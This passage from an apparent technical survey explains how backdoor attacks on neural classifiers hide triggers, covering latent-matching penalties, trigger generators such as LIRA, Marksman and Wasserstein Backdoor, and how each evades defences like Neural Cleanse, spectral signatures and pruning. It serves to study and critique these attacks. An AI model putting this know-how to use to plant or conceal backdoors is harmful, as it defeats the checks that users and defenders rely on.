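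Inside A, however, a perfect match is possible. The network can give stamped stop signs the same distribution of representations as clean speed-limit signs, because both require the same output. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, poisoned samples made up 31% of the target class. If the match were perfect and the discriminator received samples at their natural frequency, its best output would be a 31% probability of being triggered for every representation in the target class, and a probability near zero for every other representation.

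That is enough to defeat a filter that examines each class separately, since it would find no second group. But pruning by activation difference compares triggered inputs with clean inputs in general, so it would still find a gap in the neurons that indicate the target class. Removing those neurons would also damage normal classification, which may help explain why pruning remained possible but reduced accuracy so much.

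### Matching distributions at several layers

An attacker can build the restriction to the target class into the penalty itself. Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization*, compare triggered images only with clean images of the target class. They replace the discriminator with a formula, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For m clean representations x and n triggered representations y, it is

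MMD² = mean k(x_i, x_j) + mean k(y_i, y_j) − 2 · mean k(x_i, y_j),

where each mean runs over all pairs and k is a kernel, a function that measures similarity. A Gaussian kernel is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart. MMD² is large when points resemble others in their own group more than they resemble points in the other group.

For example, suppose each group is concentrated at a single point and k equals exp(−distance²/2). When the points are 3 apart, the similarity between the groups is 0.011, and MMD² is 1 + 1 − 0.022 = 1.98. MMD² falls to about 0.24 at a distance of 0.5 and to 0 when the points coincide. If the kernel were the product x · y, the formula would measure only the distance between the two means. A Gaussian kernel also responds to differences in spread and shape, and Xia and colleagues found that Gaussian kernels concealed the backdoor better.

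The experiments covered four types of trigger (a patch, a blended picture, an added signal and a warp) on four network designs. They used CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs sorted into eight categories for this purpose. The attacker controlled training and added one triggered image for every ten clean ones.

At three layers of each network, they ranked the gap between triggered and clean target-class images against two reference gaps. A rank of 1 means that it was smaller than the gap between two sets of clean images from the target class. A rank of 3 means that it was larger than the gap between the target class and its nearest neighbour among the other classes. The average ranks on CIFAR-10 were:

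| Training | Early layer | Middle layer | Last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.79 | 2.85 | 2.50 |
| Penalty on the last hidden layer only | 2.83 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| Penalty on all three layers | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

Without a penalty, triggered images were usually further from clean images of the target class than images of at least one other class were. Penalising only the last hidden layer reduced the gap there but made triggered images no harder to detect at the early layer, where activation clustering still reached an F1 score of 0.962. F1 combines the share of flagged samples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned samples that the defender flags. Xia and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks on the last hidden layer, including Tan and Shokri's, were insufficient. Their experiment supports this for an MMD penalty, but they did not test Tan and Shokri's discriminator.

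Penalising all three layers lowered activation clustering's F1 scores on CIFAR-10 from 0.979–0.997 to 0.546–0.645. A defender who flagged every image would have scored 0.667, because the test used equal numbers of clean and triggered images. Spectral signatures and a third detector, subspace reconstruction, which measures how poorly a sample fits the pattern of 200 known clean images, deteriorated in much the same way. Average clean accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 90.2%, and the ASR from 99.3% to 99.2%.

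Even so, a rank of 2 means that the difference between triggered and clean images was still larger than the difference between two clean samples. The ranking doesn't show how large the remaining difference was. The penalty also didn't stop *Neural Cleanse* from reconstructing the patch triggers.

*DUP* (2025), a study of backdoor defences for language models, tests a similar penalty on text classifiers. It adds up the distances between poisoned texts and clean texts of the target label at every layer and gives this sum a weight of 250. Such a penalty compares individual vectors rather than distributions. If the texts are paired at random, training can lower the penalty by moving the poisoned representations close to the centre of the clean group. The poisoned group may then become unusually compact, which could help a defender detect it. Other attacks use the Wasserstein distance, which measures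 how far one distribution must be shifted to match another, and train a trigger generator at the same time.

### Sharing the neurons of normal classification

Decision path coupling matches far less of the representation and aims instead to help the backdoor survive pruning and retraining. These defences can remove a backdoor if it relies on neurons that normal classification does not need, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks*, make it depend on neurons that the network cannot easily lose.

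Their method, Venom, starts with a clean network. In its last convolutional layer, they look for neurons that respond consistently to clean images of the target class. They discard neurons that respond in the same way to every class, then prefer those that also matter for several other classes, and keep ten. A neuron in such a layer produces a small grid of activations, which they treat as a vector a_n. The penalty for an image x′ with the target label is

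L_latent = Σ_n ‖ a_n(x′)/‖a_n(x′)‖₂ − r_n/‖r_n‖₂ ‖₁,

where r_n is the response of the same neuron in the clean network to a randomly chosen clean image of the target class. Dividing by the length makes the penalty compare patterns of activation and ignore their strength. It applies to both clean and poisoned images with the target label, so both move towards the behaviour of a network that never had a backdoor.

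The penalty acts mostly at the start of training, because its weight begins equal to that of the task loss and falls to 0.01 within three epochs. This schedule mattered more than the choice of neurons. Using fixed, equal weights lowered the average survivability score by 18.9 points, whereas picking ten neurons at random lowered it by 10.9. The score mainly reflects the attack success rate after a defence, but a defence that ruins the network's accuracy also counts as a success for the attacker.

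Zhao and colleagues added the penalty to eight existing attacks and tested each against eight defences that repair a finished model. Across four combinations of network and dataset, average survivability rose from 39.10% to 62.45%. On VGG with CIFAR-10, the average ASR after a defence rose from 41.76% to 71.03%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. After retraining on clean images, BadNets had an ASR of 5.93% without the penalty and 71.77% with it.

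The benefit depended on the defence. Against CLP, which prunes neurons unusually sensitive to input changes, the average ASR hardly changed, but for BadNets it fell from 34.03% to 3.02%. The pruning also reduced the BadNets model's clean accuracy to 73.11%, a large loss for the defender.

Matching ten neurons can make a backdoor harder to remove without making it harder to find. The penalty is not designed to defeat filters that search for poisoned data. When Zhao and colleagues added it to an attack that already evaded four such filters, spectral signatures caught 14.67% of the poisoned samples, up from 0.67%, and the other three caught none.

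### Latent backdoors that survive transfer learning

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "latent backdoor" in a different sense, with "latent" meaning dormant. The attack exploits transfer learning, in which someone downloads a large "teacher" network, keeps its early layers fixed, and trains new final layers for a "student" task. A normal backdoor connects the trigger to an output label, and this connection may not survive when the final layers change. The attacker here wants to target a class that the teacher doesn't have, such as an employee whom a company will later add to its face recognition system.

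The attacker first retrains the teacher with some images of this person. An optimisation then chooses a pattern for a square covering 4% of the image, so that stamped images already resemble the target at a chosen layer K. With the pattern fixed, the attacker trains the network to minimise

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · ‖ F_K(x′) − φ ‖²,

where ℓ is the classification loss, F_K(x′) is the representation of a stamped image at layer K, and φ is the average representation of the target's clean images there. Finally, the attacker restores the teacher's original output layer, removing the target label, and publishes the network. If a student keeps the first K layers fixed and adds the target as a class, its new layers receive nearly the same input for a stamped stranger as for the real target. They therefore tend to give both the same label.

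Yao and colleagues tested the attack on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, using at most 50 images of the target. The ASR in the student network was 96.6% for digits and 100% for the other three. Clean accuracy was slightly higher than with a clean teacher in three of the tasks, but for faces it fell from 97.4% to 91.8%. The trigger had to be optimised, since random patterns on traffic signs gave an ASR below 20%. The attack worked at the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected one, but was much less successful at earlier layers.

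The loss has the same form as a latent penalty, but it is meant to carry the backdoor into the student network. The backdoor stays hidden mainly because the teacher lacks the target label, so a defender who scans the teacher's classes finds nothing. Filtering the student's training data doesn't help either, because that data is clean. Of the four defences that Yao and colleagues tried, only retraining more of the teacher's layers disrupted the backdoor, and this sometimes reduced accuracy.

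## How is a trigger generator trained together with the classifier?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker fixes the trigger before training the classifier to hide it. A trigger generator is a second neural network, g, that takes an image x and produces a change to it, which serves as the trigger. This lets the attacker adjust both the trigger and the classifier during the same training run.

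Attackers first used generators to defeat defences that look for one pattern shared by all triggered images. *Neural Cleanse*, for example, searches for a single small change that sends every image to the same class. STRIP lays other pictures over a suspect input and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A fixed patch usually keeps working through the overlay, so an unusually stable prediction suggests a trigger. Both defences become less reliable if each image needs its own trigger.

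### Triggers that differ between images

In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) trained a generator jointly with the target classifier. The generator turns random noise into a patch, which the attacker places at a random position. The patches do not depend on the image, so a patch that works on one picture should also work on another.

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* removes this weakness by giving the generator the image itself as input. Two additions to the training keep each trigger specific to its image:

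- In one training step out of ten, the classifier receives an image x with the trigger made for a different image x′, and has to give x its correct label.
- A diversity loss, ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖, becomes large when two different images get similar triggers.

On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 99.32% and the clean accuracy was 94.65%. When images carried a trigger made for another image, the classifier still labelled 88.16% of them correctly. Without the mismatched-trigger step, this figure fell to about 10%, and *Neural Cleanse* detected the backdoor with an anomaly index of 9.43, well above its detection threshold of 2. Without the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. The classifier was then trained to give identical inputs two different labels, and its accuracy stayed at 10%.

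These triggers were easy to see. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) instead made the trigger hard to notice by warping the image slightly. The attacker draws random shifts for a 4 by 4 grid of points, interpolates them smoothly across the whole image, and applies the same warp to every image, without training a generator. The change in each pixel still depends on the picture, because warping only moves existing content. This breaks the assumption that a trigger is a patch that a defender can cut out or reconstruct.

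Networks trained on the subtly warped images reached a high ASR, but they had learned small pixel artefacts of the warping, which *Neural Cleanse* detected. Nguyen and Tran therefore added images with randomly altered warps and correct labels, which forced the network to respond only to the chosen warp. After this change, *Neural Cleanse* no longer flagged the models, and the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99.55%.

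ISSBA (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020, *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*) hides the trigger by steganography, the practice of concealing a message inside an image. The attacker first trains an encoder to hide a short string in a picture, together with a decoder that recovers the string. The encoder spreads the string over the whole picture as noise that depends on the picture's content. The attacker then uses the encoder to poison some training images, and the victim trains the classifier. Because the generator and the classifier are trained separately, the method is open to an attacker who can only poison the training data. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) uses the same kind of encoder against models in mobile apps.

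Li and colleagues argue that pruning, trigger reconstruction, STRIP and methods that locate triggers with heat maps depend on different images sharing a trigger. With 10% of the training data poisoned, their attack's ASR was 99.5% on 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 100% on faces. The triggers were not always specific to one image, however. When the team added noise made for one image to another, the ASR fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but only to 98.1% on faces. A defender who recovered one trigger for the face classifier could therefore have reused it on nearly any image. The noise was also stronger than "invisible" suggests, since the largest change to a pixel value on ImageNet averaged about 83 levels out of 255.

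### LIRA's two-level objective

In *LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues train the generator to find triggers that are both effective and extremely faint. Salem and colleagues had already trained a generator jointly with a classifier, although *LIRA* describes its attack as the first to learn the trigger function and the poisoned classifier together. LIRA adds a strict limit on the size of the trigger and a training procedure that works under that limit.

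The triggered image is T(x) = x + g(x). Let θ be the weights of the classifier F, ξ the weights of the generator, ℓ the classification loss, and η(y) the label the attacker wants for an image of class y. The attacker chooses θ to minimise

Σ_i [ α · ℓ(F_θ(x_i), y_i) + β · ℓ(F_θ(T_ξ*(x_i)), η(y_i)) ],

where ξ* is the value of ξ that minimises

Σ_i ℓ(F_θ(T_ξ(x_i)), η(y_i)),

and every trigger obeys the limit

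‖g_ξ(x)‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖g(x)‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Doan and colleagues set ε to 0.005 and weight the clean and backdoor losses equally, with α = β = 0.5.

The problem has two levels because the best generator depends on the classifier. For given classifier parameters θ, the lower level finds the faint changes that most reliably produce the target labels. The upper level finds the θ that works best on clean images and on the triggered images from that generator. Solving this exactly would mean training a new generator to completion after every small change to the classifier, so the attack approximates the solution by alternating updates to the generator and the classifier.

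In the first stage, the attacker keeps two copies of the generator, one that changes constantly and one that stays fixed for a whole epoch. For each batch of images, the attacker:

1. makes a trial update to the classifier, using triggers from the changing copy;
2. updates the changing copy so that its triggers work better on this trial classifier;
3. discards the trial update and makes the real one, using triggers from the fixed copy.

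At the end of the epoch, the changing copy replaces the fixed one. Doan, Lao and colleagues report in *Supplementary Materials for LIRA* that the first stage lasts 50 of 1,000 epochs. In the second stage, the attacker freezes the generator and trains only the classifier, still on both clean and triggered images.

### Why simple alternation hurt clean accuracy

Doan and colleagues compare the first stage to training a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces artificial samples and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. In LIRA, each update to the generator gives the classifier harder poisoned samples. The classifier's decision boundary shifts to fit them, which can make it misclassify clean images.

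LIRA's training is only partly like a GAN's, because its generator and classifier are both trained to reduce the backdoor loss. The two networks in a GAN are trained with opposing objectives, as are the classifier and the discriminator in Tan and Shokri's attack. In LIRA, the conflict is within the classifier, which has to give x and x + g(x) different labels even though no pixel differs by more than ε.

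If the generator and the classifier both update on every batch, the backdoor loss can fall close to zero very quickly. Doan and colleagues say training can then get stuck at a poor solution, where the classifier improves only slowly on clean images. Holding the triggers fixed for an epoch at a time solved this for handwritten digits, but on the other datasets clean accuracy was still lower than a normal classifier's.

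They suggest that the difference comes from how long the classifiers take to train. An ordinary classifier reaches its best accuracy on digits in two or three epochs but needs several hundred on the other datasets. Fifty epochs with changing triggers are far too few for those datasets, so the second stage continues training with fixed triggers. This explanation is plausible, but they give no accuracy figures for the simpler procedures, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

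### LIRA's results

The datasets were handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. Doan and colleagues report the following percentages, rounded to whole numbers:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, all-to-one | ASR, all-to-one | Clean accuracy, all-to-all | ASR, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
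| CIFAR-10 | 94 | 100 | 94 | 94 |
| German traffic signs | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 58 | 100 | 58 | 59 |

The paper's advertised 100% success rate therefore applies only to all-to-one attacks. An all-to-all attack also depends on recognising the original class, so its attack success rate roughly follows the clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, the two were about equal.

The team tested whether people could see the trigger by showing 40 participants 25 traffic-sign images and a triggered version of each, and asking which of the 50 pictures were genuine. The participants had been told beforehand how the attack works. They were wrong about 60.8% of the triggered images and 40.0% of the clean ones, which means they called about 60% of both kinds genuine and could not tell them apart.

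For WaNet, the paper gives error rates of 38.6% on triggered images and 17.4% on clean ones. These figures, and those for the three older attacks in the comparison, match the ones Nguyen and Tran published from their own test. Doan and colleagues apparently reused those results, so different people judged LIRA and the other attacks. Part of the large gap between LIRA and WaNet could therefore come from differences between the participants.

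LIRA also passed several automatic defences:

- *Neural Cleanse* gave the backdoored models anomaly scores in the normal range, and on digits and CIFAR-10 they were lower than those of clean models. The paper states the rule backwards, saying that a score below 2 indicates a backdoor, but this does not change the result.
- STRIP found predictions on triggered images about as variable as those on clean images, probably because the overlay destroys a trigger tailored to one picture.
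- Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image regions behind a prediction, produced nearly the same map for clean and triggered images.
- Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, never reduced the ASR much more than it reduced clean accuracy.

The first two results follow from giving each image its own trigger, so they provide little evidence about whether a defence that does not rely on a shared pattern would also fail.

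### Would the trigger survive in an image file?

Doan and colleagues report that LIRA changes an image by only 1/1000 to 1/200 of its values. Common image formats store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. At full brightness, the reported changes amount to

255 / 1000 ≈ 0.26 and 255 / 200 ≈ 1.3 levels.

Saving the image rounds these values to whole levels, which erases every change smaller than half a level and turns larger ones, up to 1.3, into a change of exactly one level. If the trigger raises a pixel from 200 to 200.3, the file stores 200, and if it raises the pixel to 200.9, the file stores 201.

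How much of the trigger survives rounding depends on the scale of the pixel values, which Doan and colleagues do not state. If the values run from 0 to 1, the limit of 0.005 equals about 1.3 levels, and the stronger parts of the trigger survive. If they run from −1 to 1, another common choice, the limit is about 0.64 levels, and only changes close to the maximum survive. The supplement also reports a nearly optimal attack with ε = 0.002. This limit is 0.51 levels on the first scale, so only changes within about 2% of it would survive. On the second scale it is 0.26 levels, and rounding would erase the whole trigger.

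Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a test on rounded images, so the published ASR isn't evidence that the attack would work with ordinary image files. It may well work, since a classifier could learn to respond to a pattern of one-level changes, and an attacker could include the rounding in the training. Zhong and colleagues later designed triggers made of whole-number changes. The human test may also have been affected, because ordinary screens display a limited number of levels and participants may have seen pictures with part of the trigger missing.

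Researchers did test earlier attacks with larger triggers in this way. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* reduced the colour depth of CIFAR-10 images to 3 bits, or eight levels per colour, and the ASR was still 98.76%. Nguyen and Tran photographed 50 warped images on a screen with a phone, and their attack still succeeded on 96% of them.

### Choosing the target class on demand

LIRA's attacker has to choose the target labels before training. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, let the attacker choose any class later, when presenting the image. The generator receives the desired class c along with the image and produces

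T(c, x) = x + g(c, x).

During training, the attacker gives the generator images paired with randomly chosen wrong classes, and the classifier learns to output those classes. An extra term pushes the generator to make the trigger as strong as the limit allows, so that it covers the whole image instead of a few pixels. The triggers change only once per epoch, as in LIRA's first stage. Salem and colleagues had earlier built a generator that takes the target label as input, but its patch triggers did not depend on the image.

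Doan and colleagues tested every image with every wrong label. With 10% of the samples poisoned, the ASR was between 99.7% and 100% on the same four datasets, and clean accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Planting a different patch for each class instead, at the same poisoning rate, gave an ASR of 48.7% on CIFAR-10 and only 0.3% on Tiny ImageNet, where the network would have to learn 200 patches from few examples each. With half of the samples poisoned, the patches worked well, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 5.8 points.

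This flexibility requires a stronger trigger. Marksman's limit on trigger size is 0.05, ten times LIRA's. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that is about 13 intensity levels in an 8-bit image, so rounding would hardly affect the trigger. The attack also got past Neural Cleanse, STRIP and fine-pruning, though these defences were built for backdoors with a single target.

The team then froze a trained generator and used it to poison the training data of new classifiers, including ones with a different architecture. The ASR was at least 99.1% on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. An attacker can therefore train the generator on a private classifier and then attack other classifiers only by poisoning their training data. Doan and colleagues suspect that the triggers transfer so well because the generator learns something close to adversarial examples, which often fool several models. If so,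 some of the triggers might also fool a classifier trained only on clean data, and testing this would show how much of the attack's success depends on the poisoning.

### Style-like triggers and the shortcuts they leave

A classifier may learn a simple rule even when the trigger is complicated. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) use a visual style as the trigger, such as the look of a photograph taken at sunset. They first train the generator using CycleGAN, which translates images from one style to another without matched pairs, then freeze it before they start to poison the classifier.

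A classifier trained on these images ignored most of the sunset style and relied on a purplish tint. A simple colour filter could then activate the backdoor, and a defender could find that shortcut much more easily than the full style. The shortcut was also visible inside the network, where a small number of neurons in the lower layers responded very differently to triggered images.

Their remedy, which they call detoxification, repeats the following steps:

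1. Compare activations on clean and triggered images to find the neurons with large differences.
2. Train another generator to produce images that strongly activate those neurons.
3. Add these images to the training set with their correct labels and retrain the classifier.

The retrained classifier can no longer rely on the tint, so it has to use subtler parts of the style. After several rounds, the backdoor spreads over more neurons in higher layers, and each of them differs less from normal. Cheng and colleagues report that *Neural Cleanse* and two other model scanners did not detect the resulting backdoors. Their method has no loss term that measures the distance between clean and triggered representations, so it reduces differences inside the network only indirectly, by removing one shortcut at a time.

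### Invisible in the image, visible in the hidden layers

Doan and colleagues argue that LIRA's tiny change to the image also keeps the difference in the hidden layers minimal. That doesn't follow. Suppose the classifier scores the correct class y of a clean image higher than the target class t by a margin m. With the last layer's weights written as before, the trigger has to move the representation from h to some h′ for which

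(w_t − w_y) · (h′ − h) > m,

which requires

‖h′ − h‖ > m / ‖w_t − w_y‖.

This minimum does not depend on ε. However faint the trigger is, a confident classifier has to amplify it until the representation crosses the boundary between the two classes. The loss also doesn't constrain where h′ lies within the target class's region, so h′ can be far from the representations of that class's clean images.

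Qi and colleagues found that SPECTRE removed nearly all the poisoned samples of ISSBA and the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, which shows that the gap can remain.

LIRA's supplement includes one test of the hidden layers. Doan and colleagues took 5,000 clean and 500 triggered images from each dataset, except Tiny ImageNet, and projected their representations onto the main direction of variation, as the spectral signatures defence does. The two groups overlapped completely. This is evidence that LIRA leaves no obvious shift, but the test is weak. Spectral signatures examines one class at a time, whereas the 5,000 clean traffic signs almost certainly came from several classes, since the training set has only 39,209 images in 43 classes. Differences between classes could determine the main direction and hide a shift within the target class. The test would also miss a shift along any other direction.

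Doan and colleagues found a similar overlap for Marksman using the same kind of test. In both attacks, any overlap is a by-product of training, because the objective limits only the change to the image. Wasserstein Backdoor, which the same group published after LIRA and before Marksman, adds a term that trains the generator to match the hidden representations as well.

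## What happens when the trigger generator must also match hidden representations?

In *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, Doan, Lao and Li extend LIRA's approach to the hidden layers. Their attack, Wasserstein Backdoor (WB), trains the generator to produce faint triggers that also give triggered images the same distribution of latent representations as clean images.

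They also ran the attack without the added term, which makes it almost the same as LIRA, and plotted the handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images that the network assigned to one class. The clean and triggered images formed clearly separate clusters, even though the triggers were nearly invisible. With the term included, the clusters merged.

### A latent penalty in the generator's loss

The classifier's objective is the same as in LIRA, but the generator now minimises

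Σ_i ℓ(F(T(x_i)), η(y_i)) + R(H_clean, H_trig),

where H_clean and H_trig are the sets of latent representations of clean and triggered images, and R measures how far apart the two sets are. No pixel value may change by more than 0.01, which is twice LIRA's limit.

Tan and Shokri's adversarial embedding changes the classifier's weights to hide a fixed trigger. WB applies the latent penalty only to the generator, which must change each image so that the current classifier assigns it the target label and gives it an ordinary-looking representation.

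Training has the same two stages as LIRA's. The generator and classifier first train alternately for 10 epochs on digits and 50 on the other datasets, and the classifier then trains alone for another 40 or 450 epochs, respectively. In the second stage, no loss term keeps the two groups close, so the concealment must last while the classifier changes for up to 450 epochs. Doan and colleagues do not report how the gap between the groups changes during that time.

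As written, R measures the distance between triggered images and clean images of every class. An all-to-one attack cannot bring that distance to zero and keep a high ASR, because of the total variation limit. However, Doan and colleagues explain R in terms of triggered images from one class and clean images of the target class, and they measure distances within a predicted class. This suggests that they matched the groups within the target class, where a perfect match is possible.

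### Measuring distance one direction at a time

If each distribution is a pile of sand, the Wasserstein distance reflects how much sand must move, and how far, to turn one pile into the other. Doan and colleagues chose it because more common measures of difference are hard to minimise when the distributions may not overlap.

To calculate the distance in one dimension, we sort both sets of numbers, pair them in order, and take the square root of the mean squared difference. For clean values 1, 2, 3 and triggered values 2, 4, 6, the differences are 1, 2 and 3, so the distance is √(14/3) ≈ 2.16. If the triggered values are 2, 2, 2, the mean matches that of the clean values, but the distance is still about 0.82 because the spread differs.

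Vectors of 512 numbers have no such order. The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids the problem by projecting every vector onto a direction u, which turns it into the single number u · h. It then averages the one-dimensional distances over L directions:

R ≈ [ (1/L) Σ_l W(u_l · H_clean, u_l · H_trig)² ]^½.

Nguyen's *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that the exact method splits the problem into infinitely many one-dimensional ones, which programs approximate by sampling random directions. According to Doan and colleagues, a reliable estimate usually takes 1,000 to 10,000 directions, because many directions show almost none of the difference between the two distributions.

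WB instead uses the rescaled rows of the classifier's last weight matrix as directions, one per class, so CIFAR-10 needs only ten. Projecting h onto w_c gives the score for class c, apart from its scale and bias. The penalty therefore compares the distributions of "speed limit" scores for clean and triggered images, then the distributions of their "stop" scores, and so on. In a test with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images, repeated 100 times, estimates from these directions varied much less than those from random directions.

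### Is this a valid distance?

Doan and colleagues state as a theorem that their ten-direction measure is a valid distance between probability distributions. They prove the triangle inequality in the supplement, and symmetry follows easily. A valid distance must also equal zero only when the two distributions are identical. For this they write only that the projections can be shown to be injective, meaning that different distributions always have different projections. They do not show this, and it is false for ten directions in 512 dimensions.

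Ten vectors leave at least 502 dimensions that are perpendicular to all of them. Let v be any vector in that space. Then

w_c · (h + v) = w_c · h

for every class c. If every triggered representation were shifted by v, the measured distance would stay the same however long v was.

The measure can also miss differences that appear only when directions are combined, because it compares the groups along one direction at a time. Suppose the clean representations are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the triggered ones are (0, 1) and (1, 0). On each axis both groups have the values 0 and 1, so the measured distance is zero, even though the groups differ along the diagonal.

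A penalty of zero means only that each class score has the same distribution in both groups. Activation clustering and spectral signatures use the whole hidden representation, so they could find a difference that the penalty does not measure. Random directions, redrawn at every training step, would eventually detect such a difference, but each estimate would be noisier.

The error may matter less in practice, because the classification loss also depends on h only through these ten directions. The loss therefore does not directly train the network to separate the groups in other directions, though such a separation could still arise as a side effect of what the earlier layers learn.

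The supplement gives normalised Wasserstein distances within a predicted class. The second column shows the distance between two random halves of the clean data.

| Dataset and attack | Clean and clean | Clean and LIRA | Clean and WB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all-to-one | 0.010 | 0.325 | 0.045 |
| Digits, all-to-all | 0.006 | 0.840 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 0.027 | 0.261 | 0.084 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 0.027 | 0.463 | 0.125 |

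In the hidden representations, LIRA's triggered images were roughly 10 to 140 times as far from clean images as clean images were from each other. This contradicts the earlier suggestion that a tiny change to the image makes only a minimal difference in the hidden layers. WB's distance was at least two-thirds smaller than LIRA's, but still three to five times the distance between clean images. Doan and colleagues don't say which directions they used for these measurements. If they used the ten from training, the figures leave out any differences along other directions.

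### WB's results and a comparison that mixes two measures

Matching the representations made WB only slightly less effective. Its all-to-one ASR was 99% on all four datasets, compared with 100% for LIRA. Its clean accuracy was the same as LIRA's except on Tiny ImageNet, where it was 57% instead of 58%. In all-to-all attacks, the largest loss was on digits, where the ASR fell from 99% to 96%. On CIFAR-10 it stayed at 94%.

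Doan and colleagues then compare WB with adversarial embedding under activation clustering, using the adjusted Rand index (about 0 for random clusters).

| Network and dataset | Rand index, adversarial embedding | Rand index, WB | "Attack", adversarial embedding | "Attack", WB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.182 | 0.038 | 76.4% | 99.8% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.271 | 0.014 | 91.4% | 99.7% |
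| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.642 | 0.101 | 74.3% | 99.9% |

The two "Attack" columns appear to measure different things. Tan and Shokri obtained the figures for adversarial embedding after the defender had removed a cluster and trained a new network. Doan and colleagues describe no such retraining for WB, and its figures are about the same as its ASR without any defence. The columns therefore can't show that WB is the more effective attack. The supplement also gives the attack performance of adversarial embedding as 90% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on traffic signs, without explaining why these figures differ from those in the table.

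The Rand indices measure the same quantity but come from separate experiments. Doan and colleagues repeat Tan and Shokri's published values, which came from heavily poisoned target classes, and do not give the poisoned share for WB. WB's clustering was also not always random, since an index of 0.101 corresponds to sorting about 66% of samples correctly when the two groups are of equal size. WB probably hides better from this defence, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

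When Doan and colleagues tested WB with spectral signatures, the two groups overlapped, but the test has the same design and weaknesses as LIRA's. They did not test WB against SPECTRE or SCAn, the two defences that allow for natural variation in the data.

### Pulling every triggered image towards one average

*Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (Zhong, Qian and Zhang, 2022) uses a much simpler latent penalty and an even fainter trigger. Its generator gives each pixel value a probability of rising by one level and a probability of falling by one level, each at most 0.5. A random draw then decides whether the value rises, falls or stays the same. Every change is a whole number, so saving the image does not erase any of the trigger.

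Training needs gradients, but a random draw of this kind has no useful ones. Zhong and colleagues therefore train a small network to imitate the draw, freeze it, and pass the gradients through it. A further loss term reduces the number of changes. The final triggers altered 0.73% of values on German traffic signs and 2.13% on CelebA (celebrity photographs). Without that term, the generator changed about half of the pixels, and a detector that looks for unusual frequencies in an image identified the attack with more than 90% accuracy, compared with about 50%, no better than guessing, when the term was included.

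The latent penalty is the squared distance between each triggered image's representation and the mean μ of the clean images in the target class:

L_latent = ‖ f(T(x)) − μ ‖².

The combined loss for both the generator and the classifier includes a latent penalty, which compares the hidden representations of triggered images with a target representation, μ. Averaged over many triggered images, the penalty equals the squared distance between their mean representation and μ, plus the total variance of their representations. It is therefore smallest when every triggered image has the same representation, μ.

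Minimising this penalty is different from matching the two distributions. With the clean values 1, 2, 3 from earlier, triggered values of 2, 2, 2 have a penalty of 0, while triggered values of 1, 2, 3, which match the clean values exactly, have a penalty of 0.67. Spectral signatures would keep triggered samples that sit at the mean, because it removes samples far from the mean. But a defender could look for samples that are too close to it. If clean representations have variance 1 in each of 512 directions, they typically lie about 22.6 from their mean, so triggered images clustered at the mean would stand out.

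Zhong and colleagues did not test clustering or spectral methods, so their claim that the groups are inseparable rests mainly on their pruning results. The penalty clearly helped against pruning. Without it, removing 504 neurons from the CelebA network reduced the ASR to 23.46% and lowered clean accuracy by only about 3%. When the penalty was used, pruning could not remove the backdoor without also damaging clean accuracy.

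The attack can target any class, and its attack success rate was at least 99.79% on both datasets. Clean accuracy was 97.61% on traffic signs and 79.17% on CelebA, both about half a percentage point lower than with normal training.

### Keeping the features of the original class

*DEFEAT* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues) compares each image with its own triggered version. The attack learns one faint noise pattern φ and adds it to every image, rather than using a generator to produce a new trigger for each. It alternates between improving φ and training the classifier. The latent penalty applies only to the classifier, whereas in WB it applies only to the generator.

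Before poisoning, the attacker attaches small auxiliary classifiers to several hidden layers and trains them on clean data to predict the image's class. The attacker then freezes them. If a_l(x) is the vector of class scores from the auxiliary classifier at layer l, the penalty is the mean absolute value of

a_l(x) − a_l(x + φ),

with each layer given equal weight. A stamped stop sign should therefore still look like a stop sign to the auxiliary classifiers, even though the network's final output is "speed limit". The network has to carry the backdoor in features that the auxiliary classifiers ignore.

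The penalty may make poisoned samples easier to find when a defence examines one class at a time. The defence compares a poisoned stop sign labelled "speed limit" with real speed-limit signs, and the penalty encourages the poisoned sign to keep features that the real ones lack. Chen and colleagues explained the success of activation clustering similarly. Zhao and colleagues did not test activation clustering or spectral signatures.

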